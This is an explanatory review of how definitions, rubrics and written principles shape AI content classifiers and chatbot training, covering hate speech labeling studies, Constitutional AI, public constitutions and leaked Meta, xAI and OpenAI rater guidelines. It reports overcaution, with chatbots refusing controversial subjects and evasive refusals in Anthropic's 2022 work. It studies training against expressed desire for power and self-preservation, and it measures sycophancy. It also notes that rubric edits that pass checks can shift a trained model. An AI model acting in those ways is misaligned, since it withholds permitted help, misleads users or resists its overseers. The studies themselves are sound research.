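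The models' average stated confidence was between 85% and 91% under every definition, including those that didn't belong to the dataset. Casanova and colleagues reasonably point out that a model can report high confidence about what its instructions imply even if they are the wrong instructions. A moderation team that accidentally pasted last year's policy into the prompt could not expect low confidence scores to reveal the mistake.

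### Building a hate speech definition from parts

Whole definitions differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell which part matters. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) breaks 20 definitions of hate speech into 14 elements. Four are nearly always needed: a form of communication, a target, malevolent content, and a link to characteristics that people attribute to the target's group. Others add detail to these four, such as a list of characteristics. The rest add something new, such as possible consequences, exceptions, or a statement that hate speech can be implicit.

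The researchers recombined the elements in fixed wording, so that definitions would differ only in which elements they contained. They tested the definitions with three small language models on three sets of 3,901 texts each: HateCheck's artificial sentences, and samples from Dynamically Generated Hate Speech and Measuring Hate Speech. The table shows macro-F1 as a percentage.

| Texts | Model | No definition | Dataset's own definition | Best of 17 constructed definitions |
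|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | Llama-3 | 84.82 | 76.72 | 80.14 |
| HateCheck | Mistral | 78.57 | 75.10 | 81.69 |
| HateCheck | Flan-T5 | 72.18 | 75.95 | 76.29 |
| Dynamically Generated | Llama-3 | 72.07 | 73.86 | 74.24 |
| Dynamically Generated | Mistral | 56.05 | 53.83 | 62.17 |
| Dynamically Generated | Flan-T5 | 60.99 | 62.43 | 64.19 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | Llama-3 | 75.94 | 74.17 | 74.67 |
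| Measuring Hate Speech | Mistral | 79.12 | 77.10 | 78.22 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | Flan-T5 | 74.21 | 74.79 | 75.54 |

In five of the nine rows, the dataset's own definition did worse than no definition. The results in the last column are better, but they are somewhat inflated because the best of 17 attempts on the same texts will partly reflect luck.

The most striking result is Llama-3's eight-point drop on HateCheck. Melis and colleagues suspect data leakage, meaning that HateCheck's sentences and labels were in the model's training data. If the model had memorized the labels, a definition couldn't improve its score and could only lower it. Nobody outside Meta can easily check for leakage because the company hasn't published the training data.

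Definitions may have made Llama-3 stricter than HateCheck's labels require, which would be a simpler explanation than leakage. Melis and colleagues also found that Llama-3 tended to flag harmless sentences, and that with a definition it flagged more of them but missed less hate speech. Testing the model on new sentences in the style of HateCheck would help to decide between the two explanations, because the model can't have memorized them. If Llama-3 still did better without a definition, leakage would be an unlikely explanation.

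Exceptions had the clearest effect of any single element. HateCheck includes harmless sentences that are easy to mistake for hate speech. Mistral got 34.8% of these wrong without a definition and 23.3% wrong with one that excluded attacks on someone's personality, ideas or opinions. But adding this exception to the definition that had worked best for Mistral on HateCheck lowered the overall score from 81.69 to 78.62, presumably because the model then applied the exception to some real hate speech.

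Some errors were much harder to fix. Llama-3 wrongly flagged about 94% of a group of sentences that quote hate speech to condemn it. It seems to have reacted to the quoted words and not to the speaker's reason for quoting them.

Llama-3 scored 74.17 with the Measuring Hate Speech definition and 70.72 with the researchers' basic definition, which has the same elements but different wording. A difference of three or four points between two definitions may therefore have little to do with what they cover.

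None of the 14 elements concerns whether a dominant group can be a victim, so the experiment can't show how the models would respond to different rules on that question. Those rules decide whether "Men are pigs" is hate speech, and they are one of the main points on which real rubrics differ.

### The same definition in a different task

Human raters label differently when the layout of a task changes, and so do language models. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* kept the definitions of hate speech and offensive language constant and varied whether models labeled the two categories together or separately, whether they labeled tweets one at a time or in batches of six, and whether they gave a confidence score. Seven models labeled the same 3,000 tweets under all 12 designs, three times each.

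The models labeled between 14.5% and 53.0% of tweets as hate speech, depending on the model and design. Much of this variation came from the choice of model. With the same definition in the prompt, GPT-5.4 applied the label to 18.6% of tweets on average and GPT-4o-mini to 39.8%. That 21-point gap is nearly as large as the one Casanova and colleagues found between narrow and broad definitions.

With the model and design fixed, labels were very consistent between runs, with a median Fleiss' kappa of 0.91. Median agreement on a similar measure was 0.76 between two designs and 0.54 between the models and the human majority. A project that tested its setup by running it three times could therefore conclude that its measurement was reliable, even if a seemingly minor change to the design would have given different results.

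The design effects also varied in direction. Batching tweets raised the share labeled hate speech for three models and lowered it for four, so there is no general correction. Even asking for a confidence score raised the share of tweets labeled offensive by 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share labeled hate speech by one point.

Studies that change only the definition avoid most of this, since the same design affects both results. But few of them test more than one design, and another might have given a larger or smaller difference. I would be more convinced by an effect that appeared across several designs.

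### Models built to read a policy

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is trained specifically to apply a policy in its prompt, as is Mistral's Shieldstral, according to *Iris Content Guard* (2026). The study's own model receives no policy text when it labels a conversation. In 2026, Meta's Oversight Board held a consultation on language models in moderation.

These models apply a policy in different ways. Gpt-oss-safeguard writes out several steps of reasoning before its verdict. CoPE, which Chakrabarti and colleagues trained on contradictory versions of the same policies, gives a yes-or-no answer in under a fifth of a second. Speed matters because a platform may have to check every post. Shieldstral answers one question about one document at a time, so *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) gave it the full policy of the social network Bluesky ten times per post, once for each kind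 of harm, and then chose the harm with the highest score.

How much a policy improves a model's labeling depends on what the policy contains. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) compared several versions on a company's moderation data. The average F1 was 0.68 with no policy, 0.69 with a short description of the task, and 0.75 with a longer, AI-drafted policy. A human-written policy averaged about 0.85. Similarly, Röttger and colleagues found that human raters given a one-sentence definition agreed with each other no more than raters given none.

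CoPE did well on versions of policies that it hadn't seen in training, but those came from the same team and covered the same seven kinds of harm. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, set a harder test with 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots and 3,000 policies, which contain about 20 rules each. A model had to name exactly the rules that a conversation broke. The test has three levels:

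- At the first level, the model can judge each rule separately.
- The second adds exceptions that waive a rule and conditions that make it stricter.
- The third rewrites the policy in invented terms, so that the model can't rely on what it already knows about safety.

GPT-5.5 did best of the 15 models, five of which were built to take a policy as input. It identified the exact set of broken rules in 54.0% of cases at the first level, 35.3% at the second and 12.9% at the third.

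These scores are lower than the models' accuracy on individual rules, because a mistake on any one of the 20 rules makes the whole answer wrong. If a model judged each rule independently and got 97% of them right, it would find the exact set 54% of the time. By the same rough calculation, the other two scores correspond to about 95% and 90% per rule. These figures are only illustrations, because errors on related rules are unlikely to be independent.

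The drop at the third level resembles the results of the label-swap tests. The underlying rules have the same structure, but their terms no longer have a familiar meaning, and the model does much worse. Part of the drop may come from having to learn new words. Zhang and colleagues describe the invented terms as a diagnostic tool and don't suggest that real policies look like this. A rubric that redefines "hate speech" falls between the second and third levels, since its words are familiar but may be defined in an unfamiliar way.

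### Nine platforms' rules, one judge

Karg's website *Would it stay up?* applies CoPE to rules that platforms have published. It covers 29 versions of nine platforms' hate speech rules from 2022 to 2026. (Truth Social has no such rule, so the website uses its full guidelines instead.) CoPE judges the same statement under each version. The test statements include derogatory claims about migrants, trans people, gay people, men and Dalits, who are at the bottom of the South Asian caste system.

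The statement and the model stay the same, so a different verdict must come from the change in the rule's text. This is a very direct form of propagation, though a new version of a rule may change several clauses at once. Karg excluded versions that only reworded a rule or changed the page's layout, and notes that the verdicts are a model's reading of the rules, not a record of what the platforms remove.

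Some platforms have milder penalties than removal, such as a warning label or reduced reach. Karg asks CoPE about each penalty separately, because asking about two at once changed its answers. The website marks any verdict with less than 65% confidence as borderline. On statements with a known answer, most of the model's mistakes were below that threshold.

The exceptions were short, broad rules. Snapchat bans content that "demeans, defames, or promotes discrimination" on grounds that include religion and immigration status. Karg had written a statement that criticized immigration policy and should stay up, but CoPE removed it under three versions of Snapchat's rule. Under the 2022 version, it also removed a criticism of a religion's teaching. Its confidence reached 79%. It made the same kind of mistake with TikTok's 2023 rule, at 73% confidence.

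Karg attributes the errors to the rules, which do little to distinguish attacks on people from criticism of ideas or policies. That is plausible, especially since Chakrabarti and colleagues trained CoPE on unusually clear policies. Facebook's reviewers had an explicit distinction between "I hate Islam" and "I hate Muslims", but a model given Snapchat's sentence has to draw that distinction itself. The published rule doesn't make clear what Snapchat meant, so CoPE's answer may or may not be a mistake. Rerunning the same statements with one added sentence that permits criticism of beliefs and policies would show how much of the problem comes from the wording.

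## Experiments that train chatbots on different principles

A definition in a prompt affects a chatbot only while it remains in the prompt. Training can make the effect last, because a chatbot trained on thousands of comparisons labeled using a rubric can follow it without having it in the prompt. As with classifiers, researchers can test how much the rubric matters by training a separate model on each version of the rubric.

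### How comparisons change a chatbot's answers

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure for preference training. Developers first fine-tune a language model on examples of good answers. They then have it write two answers to each of many requests and ask raters which is better. Next, they train a reward model to predict the raters' choices by giving each answer a numerical score. Finally, they train the chatbot to write high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned model.

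Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model of choice. It assumes that every answer has a reward, r, and that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

When two answers have equal rewards, raters have a 50% chance of choosing either one. If P is the probability that raters choose answer A over answer B, then r_A − r_B = ln(P / (1 − P)), so developers can work out the difference in rewards from how often raters choose each answer.

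In the earlier example, a user asks for a joke about men, and the chatbot can either refuse or answer with a mild insult. Under the old rubric, raters choose each answer half the time, so the reward gap is zero. Under a new rubric that counts any insult to a group as hateful, raters prefer the refusal 70% of the time, so the gap becomes ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

The effect of that gap on the chatbot depends on the penalty, whose strength developers set with a number called β. In the ideal result of training, the probability of each answer is proportional to

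(probability before training) × exp(reward / β)

Training therefore multiplies the odds of a refusal against a joke by exp(gap/β). With β = 0.5, that factor is (7/3)², or about 5.4. If the two answers were equally likely before training, the chatbot refuses about 84% of the time afterward. The table shows the result for other values of β, and for a chatbot that refused 1% of the time before training.

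| β | Refusals, starting from 50% | Refusals, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 70% | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 5.2% |
| 0.1 | Over 99.9% | 98% |

With β = 0.5 and equal starting odds, the new definition moves the raters' choices by 20 percentage points and the chatbot's answers by 34, so training can amplify a change in the labels. But if the chatbot almost never refused before training, it may still almost never refuse afterwards, and the change in the labels can barely show in its answers.

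This calculation assumes that the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters, that the reward model has learned the gap exactly, and that training reaches its ideal result. It also assumes that the chatbot has only two possible answers. With more answers, the odds between these two would change in the same way, but the chatbot would give each of them less often.

The model also gives the same result whether 70% of raters always prefer the refusal or every rater prefers it 70% of the time. In the first case, 30% of raters consistently apply a different definition, but the chatbot gives their preferred answer only 16% of the time. This underrepresents their view, though less than a majority vote would.

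Some of these assumptions have held up reasonably well. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) compared differences in reward scores with people's choices. The Bradley–Terry formula fitted those choices very well for a reward model trained only on judgments of helpfulness. But the paper found that reward models became unreliable when training pushed a chatbot towards very high scores.

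Rafailov and colleagues' method, DPO, would ideally produce the same result, but it trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

Neither method recovers the definition that raters had in mind. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a comparison doesn't reveal how much a rater valued caution or brevity. A rater who prefers the refusal to the joke may object to insulting men, dislike jokes in general, or like short answers. The reward model has to infer the reason from many such choices, and it may infer the wrong one.

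### Letting raters decide what "harmless" means

In 2022 experiments at Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers chat with a model and choose between two answers at every turn. Some workers chose the more helpful answer, while others tried to provoke bad behavior and chose the more harmful one. The researchers told workers that lying isn't helpful but otherwise mostly "let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit".

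This was close to descriptive annotation, and it recorded the views of few people. At one stage, roughly 20 workers had supplied about 80% of the data. Anthropic's researchers selected workers for the quality of their writing rather than for how they judged answers. When the researchers labeled a sample themselves, they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time. Random guessing between two answers would give 50% agreement, so the chance-corrected agreement was about 0.26.

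The resulting chatbot often refused to discuss controversial subjects. Anthropic later traced this to the crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. Such replies are harmless in a narrow sense, and nobody had told the workers to use a different definition of harmlessness.

Later that year, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, changed the instructions for workers who compared finished chatbots. If two answers were equally harmless, workers should prefer the one that explained its objection over the one that avoided the subject. A chatbot trained only to be helpful and one trained to be both helpful and harmless then differed much less in measured harmlessness than in the earlier study. The researchers think this was because the new instruction penalized the second chatbot's evasive answers. But they had also recruited workers through a different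 company and improved the underlying models, so the comparison can't isolate the instruction's effect.

### Replacing raters' judgments with written principles

The main purpose of *Constitutional AI* was to train a harmless chatbot without human labels for harm. The researchers wrote a list of principles, which they called a constitution, and used it in two stages.

In the first stage, a chatbot answers a harmful request, criticizes its answer under a randomly chosen principle and rewrites it. The researchers then fine-tune a model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, this model writes two answers to each request, and another language model judges which better satisfies a principle. These judgments replace the raters' choices in preference training. The researchers generated 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness this way and combined them with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness.

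This method lets developers change the principles and generate new labels without recruiting anyone. But the principles were not operational definitions. Under one of them, the judge had to pick the less harmful answer by choosing what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say. The judge still had to decide what such a person would consider harmful, much as the crowdworkers had.

For each comparison, the researchers drew one of 16 principles at random for judging the answers, so each principle was used for about 11,400 labels. Rewriting one principle could therefore change at most about 6% of the harmlessness labels, and probably far fewer, because the old and new wording would often favor the same answer. If a developer revised one principle and saw no change in the chatbot, that wouldn't show that principles don't matter.

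Bai and colleagues rewrote several principles after their chatbot became preachy and began adding phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to many of its answers. They told the judge to avoid choosing overreactive or accusatory answers, which seemed to help, but they did not measure the effect. They also varied the number of principles in the first stage and found no significant effect on harmlessness scores.

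Anthropic has since replaced a simple list of principles with a much fuller document, *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*. *Claude’s Constitution* states that its content directly shapes Claude's behavior, but testing that claim requires models trained on different principles.

### Specific traits or the good of humanity

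In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested different sets of principles for stopping chatbots from expressing five traits, including a desire for power and a desire for self-preservation. One set had four principles directly addressing each trait. Another set had nine principles, all variations on the question of which answer was better for humanity.

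The researchers used each set of principles to label the same pairs of answers, then trained a reward model on each set of labels. Only the principles differed, so they should account for any systematic difference between the reward models. Several of the general principles mention an AI's own interests or the threat it poses, so they partly covered the traits.

The reward model trained on specific principles did somewhat better on questions about the traits, though for some traits the two models were nearly equal. The model trained on general principles did worst on whether an AI should insist on an identity of its own, where it rated the harmless answer higher only about 60% of the time. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait is less connected to the good of humanity.

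The ranking reversed on ordinary harmful content, where the model trained on general principles agreed more often with crowdworkers about which of two answers was less harmful. A model trained on a narrow definition apparently learns more about the cases named in it and less about others. The general principles were effective against the traits only in the largest model, which had 175 billion parameters.

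Kundu and colleagues then trained chatbots with the general principles. One of these chatbots, which also learned from human judgments of helpfulness, was nearly as helpful and harmless as a chatbot trained with the earlier constitution, and it expressed much less desire for power. This comparison is less controlled because the researchers also used different requests and labeling methods for the two chatbots.

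The chatbots trained on general principles mostly declined to take a position when the researchers asked whether they agreed with statements about politics, religion and ethics. One said that it would not express an opinion on welcoming immigrants. The principles seem to have caused this reluctance, although nobody had asked for it and none of the nine principles mentions immigration or politics.

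How harmless a chatbot seemed also depended on the graders' rubric. A chatbot trained on the general principles without any helpfulness data became evasive. Crowdworkers, who were instructed to penalize evasiveness, gave it lower harmlessness scores late in training. But it scored as the most harmless of the three chatbots on an automatic measure based on older ratings, from raters who had not been given that instruction.

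Kundu and colleagues acknowledge that leaving the AI to interpret general principles is a "potentially huge problem", because its interpretation will depend on its original training data, which reflects particular cultures, languages and periods. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that the resulting bias may be hard to notice before anyone uses the system. Human raters given a one-sentence definition of hate speech mostly fell back on their own views, and a model told to do what is best for humanity similarly has to fall back on what it learned in training.

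### Principles from a public vote

People outside AI companies can also write a constitution. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), about a thousand American adults proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. The researchers removed duplicates and unusable proposals, leaving 275 statements.

The researchers used the votes to sort participants into two groups with different opinions. They scored each statement by estimating the share of each group that agreed with it and multiplying the two shares. A statement needed a score of about 0.72 to enter the constitution. A statement with 95% support in one group and 60% in the other would score only 0.57, so it would be left out even though a majority of each group agreed with it.

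This protects the smaller group from being outvoted, but it also removes many of the questions on which people disagree. If one group wanted insults to men to count as hate speech and the other didn't, neither position could enter the constitution, and something else would determine how the trained model treats those insults.

About half of the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's own. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described what a chatbot should do instead of what it should avoid.

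Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the human helpfulness data, the requests, the number of training steps and the random seed. Their experiment is therefore one of the best-controlled tests of how written principles affect a finished chatbot.

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
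| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0 | 22 |
| Social bias (BBQ) | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |

An Elo score summarizes how often people prefer one model's answers to another's. The 22-point difference in harmlessness means people would prefer the model trained on Anthropic's constitution about 53% of the time. This difference is barely statistically significant, and the difference in helpfulness isn't significant.

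The bias result is clearer. BBQ tests whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a text doesn't contain enough information to answer a question. For example, the text might mention a grandfather and his grandson, and the question might be which of them had trouble with a phone. Bias fell comparatively sharply for disability, which fits the public constitution's emphasis on accessibility.

The lower bias scores in all nine categories come from the same two models, so they are weaker evidence than nine independent tests would be. The researchers also didn't repeat the training with other random seeds to see how much the scores vary by chance. The public constitution's preference for impartiality may have made its model more reluctant to guess, which is the right response to this kind of question. That would still be an effect of the principles, but it would show little about how the model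 treats people in other situations.

A test of political opinions supports the same conclusion. Both models most resembled the same political groups, but the one trained on the public constitution matched every group's survey answers less closely, by two to three percentage points. Huang and colleagues think the match was weaker because that model declined to give an opinion more often.

That model was more willing to answer questions about factual controversies. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained at length why scientists accept that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. A general principle about objectivity can change how a chatbot handles misinformation. But the researchers chose such questions to bring out differences, and they didn't count how often each model behaved this way.

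### Positive and negative wording

The public constitution tends to describe good behavior, which raises the question of whether that wording works better. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 185 principles and had a small language model, Llama-3-8B, use each one to choose between pairs of answers in 1,800 conversations. On average, its choices matched people's 57.8% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

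Positively worded principles, such as choosing the most reliable answer, had 27% higher odds of matching people's choices than negatively worded ones. Kyrychenko and colleagues describe this as a 27% higher likelihood, which overstates the difference. If a negative principle matched people's choices 55% of the time, a positive one with 27% higher odds would match them only about 61% of the time. Principles about an assistant's character had 5% lower odds of matching than those about its behavior.

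Even these differences may not come from the wording, because the positive and negative principles also covered different subjects. Two of the worst principles were about avoiding financial advice and being cautious with medical advice. Neither helps to choose between two answers about cooking, however it is worded. A better test would state each principle both positively and negatively.

Kyrychenko and colleagues also trained two small models, one on 58 principles from Anthropic's constitution and one on 15 of them. They compared each trained model's answers with the original model's, using Llama-3-8B to judge which answer better satisfied each principle. Eight of the ten principles that the trained models followed best were negatively worded, and eight of the ten they followed worst were positively worded, which reverses the earlier pattern. The researchers suggest that models learn concrete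 prohibitions more easily than abstract ideals.

The training may not have taught the principles very well in general. Averaged over all 58 principles, the judge preferred the trained models' answers only about 46% of the time. On a principle about putting humanity first, it preferred them about 25% of the time. This may be because the training conversations were all about avoiding harm, which could make a model cautious at the expense of everything else. The judge's mistakes may also have affected these figures.

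Removing 43 of the 58 principles made little difference. The model trained on the remaining 15 was better than the model trained on all 58 at resisting attempts to bypass its safety training (0.68 against 0.58) and about equally good at refusing misuse (0.69 against 0.70). Many of the removed principles probably favored the same answers as those that remained. The number of principles in a constitution is therefore a poor guide to how much it will affect a model.

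Small changes in wording can still have large effects on particular subjects. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* that rubric edits that passed standard checks could change an LLM judge's preferences, and that models trained on the judge's labels inherited the change.

### Training a model on the reasons for a rule

A written principle can also affect a model without changing any labels. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about a specification of how a model should behave and why. This step came after the models' general training but before fine-tuning on examples of good behavior.

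In one experiment, researchers taught two models different reasons for the same preferences about cheese. One model's specification explained the preferences by a belief that things should be affordable, and the other's explained them by pro-American values. The researchers then fine-tuned both models on the same conversations, in which an assistant expressed those preferences. Afterward, each model applied the value from its own specification more widely.

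This is a clear exception to the formula s × c × g, under which a definition that changes no labels has no effect. The formula covers only what a model learns from labels, but these models had also read explanations of the labels. Suppose two models learn from the same decisions to remove insults to women. If one has read that all groups deserve protection and the other that only vulnerable groups do, they might treat "Men are pigs" differently. The cheese experiment makes this plausible, but hate speech is a harder case because models already have many associations with it.

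Such effects may not survive later training. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained a model on documents about misaligned AI. The model behaved worse in situations similar to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after it learned to reason through problems. The effect also didn't carry over to more realistic tests. OpenAI's documents did not explain a specification, so this result doesn't contradict the cheese experiment. It is still a reason to test the finished chatbot as well as an early version.

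*RubricOpt* (2026) alternates between training a model under a written rubric and having the trained model rewrite that rubric for the next round. Its main tests leave the rubric out of the prompt, so any benefit must come from training. Each rubric clause must correspond to one of eight fixed factors, which limits how much the model can rewrite. A term's meaning could still change over several rounds without any person choosing the new definition.

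### Truthfulness labels and political lean

Labels can also have effects that don't follow from any written principle. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to prefer true statements to false ones, then tested whether the models preferred left-leaning or right-leaning political statements.

The researchers used four collections of true and false statements. One drew on facts from Wikipedia, one on school science, and one on questions that tend to make models repeat falsehoods. The fourth contained very obvious facts and falsehoods generated by language models. The researchers trained models of three sizes on each collection and repeated each of the 12 combinations five times with different splits of the data.

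The political test had 13,855 pairs of statements, each with one statement from the left and one from the right on the same topic. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the reward models gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average, and larger models usually leaned further left. Three existing reward models, trained on ordinary human preferences, also leaned left.

Fulay and colleagues removed the political content they found in the data before training, but the political lean remained. That content made up about 2% of one collection and less than 1% of the others, and it included 35 science questions about climate change.

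Writing style could also cause the political lean. If false statements and right-leaning statements both contained more words like "not", a reward model might penalize those words instead of the falsehood. To test this, the researchers trained a simple model that looks only at short sequences of words. It showed a similar lean when trained on the generated facts, so style may explain that case. On the other three collections, its results had no clear relationship to those of the larger models.

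Another possibility is that left-leaning statements in the test were more often true. This might explain some of the lean on climate change, but it is a weaker explanation for the especially strong lean on labor unions. Statements about unions are often about what is fair or desirable, so a reward model can't rank them by truth alone. The lean also reversed on some topics, including taxes and the death penalty.

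The lean may instead come from the models' original training on large amounts of text. All 12 combinations started from the same family of models, Pythia, and nearly all leaned the same way despite the different collections. They were also all tested on statements written by GPT-3.5, which may have made the left-leaning ones more agreeable or more like ordinary factual prose. Fulay and colleagues leave the cause open.

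Training the same models on randomly shuffled truth labels would help narrow down why they lean left. If they still leaned left, the labels could not be the cause. If the lean disappeared, the cause would have to be something about learning to separate these true statements from these false ones. Even then, the result wouldn't show the effect of changing the definition of truth, since the researchers never labeled the same statements under two definitions.

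Fulay and colleagues tested only reward models, so it is also unclear how much of the lean a chatbot trained with them would pick up. The mathematics of preference training suggests that even a small lean could matter. Suppose a left-leaning answer has a reward 0.05 higher than a right-leaning one, and the two are equally likely before training. With β = 0.5, the chatbot would give the left-leaning answer about 52% of the time, which few users would notice. With β = 0.1, it would give that answer about 62% of the time.

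## Guidelines and behavior of deployed chatbots

Researchers who train their own models can change one principle and keep everything else the same. With chatbots that hundreds of millions of people use, outsiders usually see only the answers. But journalists have obtained some of the instructions that Meta, xAI and OpenAI wrote for staff and raters, and anyone can question the chatbots and compare their answers with those instructions.

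### Meta's exception for demeaning statements

Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025), by Jeff Horwitz, describes an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document defines which chatbot behaviors staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's AI products. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist approved it.

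Meta's standards prohibit hate speech but let the chatbot "create statements that demean people on the basis of their protected characteristics". Meta's example of an acceptable answer is a paragraph arguing that black people are less intelligent than white people. TechCrunch's *Leaked Meta AI rules show chatbots were allowed to have romantic chats* quotes the sample text, which states this as fact and then mentions IQ. The exception makes sense only if "hate speech" has a narrower meaning here than in the definition Bäumler and colleagues adopted, which covers any language that "attacks or diminishes" a group.

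Meta may have reasoned that the user asked for the paragraph. Evelyn Douek, who studies platforms' speech rules at Stanford Law School, was puzzled by the exception and told Horwitz that producing such material is different from letting a user post it. Meta has separate rules for users' posts, and Douek's distinction would suggest stricter ones for the chatbot.

The standards treat false statements similarly. The chatbot could write an article alleging that a living British royal has chlamydia, a claim the document calls "verifiably false", if it added a disclaimer. This makes some sense as a definition of misinformation, since a reader who sees the disclaimer isn't misled, but anyone who copies the article can delete the disclaimer.

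It is hard to tell how much these rules affected training. Meta wrote that the rules don't necessarily describe "ideal or even preferable" answers. A rater comparing the racist paragraph with a polite refusal might therefore find both acceptable and have to choose on other grounds. If most raters chose the refusal, preference training would teach the chatbot to refuse, and it would appear to follow a stricter rule than the one Meta had written.

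Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After questions from Horwitz, it removed passages that allowed chatbots to flirt with children. Spokesman Andy Stone called those passages erroneous and inconsistent with company policy. He said Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters had flagged, and the company did not comment on the example about race.

The Wall Street Journal had already reported that Meta's chatbots flirted with teenagers, so their behavior matched the document on flirting. However, a model trained on a lot of romantic fiction might flirt even without a rule that permits it. Horwitz reports what the rule on demeaning statements allowed, but not how often the chatbot complied with requests for them.

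### xAI's examples of "woke" answers

xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, asked its raters to look for one kind of bias in particular. Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on 'woke'*, from February 2025, draws on internal documents and conversations with seven current and former employees. New raters, whom xAI calls tutors, had to read a training document that warned them about "woke ideology" and "cancel culture" in the answers of its chatbot, Grok.

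xAI's document defines wokeness as being "aware of and actively attentive to important societal facts and issues", especially racial and social justice. A tutor would have little reason to mark an answer down for fitting that definition. xAI added that wokeness had become "a breeding ground for bias", but the working definition was in the graded examples. xAI classed these either as "a shining example of what Grok should be" or as a violation of its principles.

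One example asked whether white people can be affected by racism. xAI wanted "a hard yes" and classed an answer about the impact of racism on marginalized groups as a violation. But racism is a contested concept too. Some people use the word for any prejudice based on race, and others for a system that disadvantages minorities. In this example, xAI settled the definition for its tutors without mentioning the disagreement.

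Other examples are less one-sided. When a user asked whether misgendering or nuclear war would do more harm, the approved answer still called misgendering "hurtful and disrespectful". xAI objected to an answer about diversity at Disney partly because Grok had denied having opinions and then given one, a contradiction that a left-leaning rater might also dislike. Four workers thought the training heavily favored right-wing beliefs, while another, who had worked elsewhere in the industry, called it "very normal work".

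The document also told tutors that Grok should avoid saying that both sides have merit "when, in fact, they do not". Most people would agree with this when the question is whether the Earth is flat. For abortion or immigration, the tutor has to decide whether both sides have merit, and the rule doesn't help with that.

### Grok's answers under different system prompts

The New York Times measured Grok's politics with 41 questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, reporters ran the chatbot with system prompts that xAI had used at different times. A system prompt gives a chatbot standing instructions before the user's first message.

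By July 11, 2025, the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those on government and the economy. But its answers to about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the Times, as quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025). Digital Watch's *Musk’s influence puts Grok at the centre of AI bias debate* adds that later changes brought Grok closer to neutral again.

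xAI's new instructions that July included assuming that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", according to NBC News' *Grok, Elon Musk's AI chatbot, seems to get right-wing update*. Around the same time, Grok told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation, Fortune (2025) reported. The instruction doesn't specify a position on abortion, so it isn't very surprising that some answers moved the other way.

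If the reporters ran every prompt on the same underlying model, the differences came from the prompts rather than the tutors. The test is then good evidence that a few written sentences can shift a deployed chatbot's answers within days, but it doesn't show what effect the training document had.

Some users found Grok 3 surprisingly left-leaning when xAI released it in February 2025, although tutors were already using the document. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Grok Grok*, while admitting to having no specific evidence, guessed that such attitudes emerge from ordinary training, helped by other chatbots' answers in the training data. The guess is compatible with Fulay and colleagues' finding that reward models trained to prefer true statements usually leaned left. It's also possible that the tutors moved Grok to the right from a starting point even further left.

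### What OpenAI's raters look for

Hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI, as Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* for the news site 404 Media. They summarize what they think the user wants, then rate and critique several possible answers. The summary matters because two raters who understand a request differently will grade the same answer by different standards.

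According to one instruction guide, an excellent response understands the user's intent, gives helpful and accurate assistance, and is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". The documents also show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and to avoid presenting itself as a person. None of the criteria Cox quotes concerns political bias.

OpenAI's guide leaves raters to decide what counts as "appropriately warm." Anthropic used a more specific standard when it measured sycophancy in conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. In a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quotes, Anthropic says its classifier checked whether Claude pushed back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall, but in 38% of those about spirituality. If a grieving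 user believes that a bird at the window was a sign from a dead parent, an answer that goes along with the belief might be appropriately warm under OpenAI's guide and sycophantic under Anthropic's standard.

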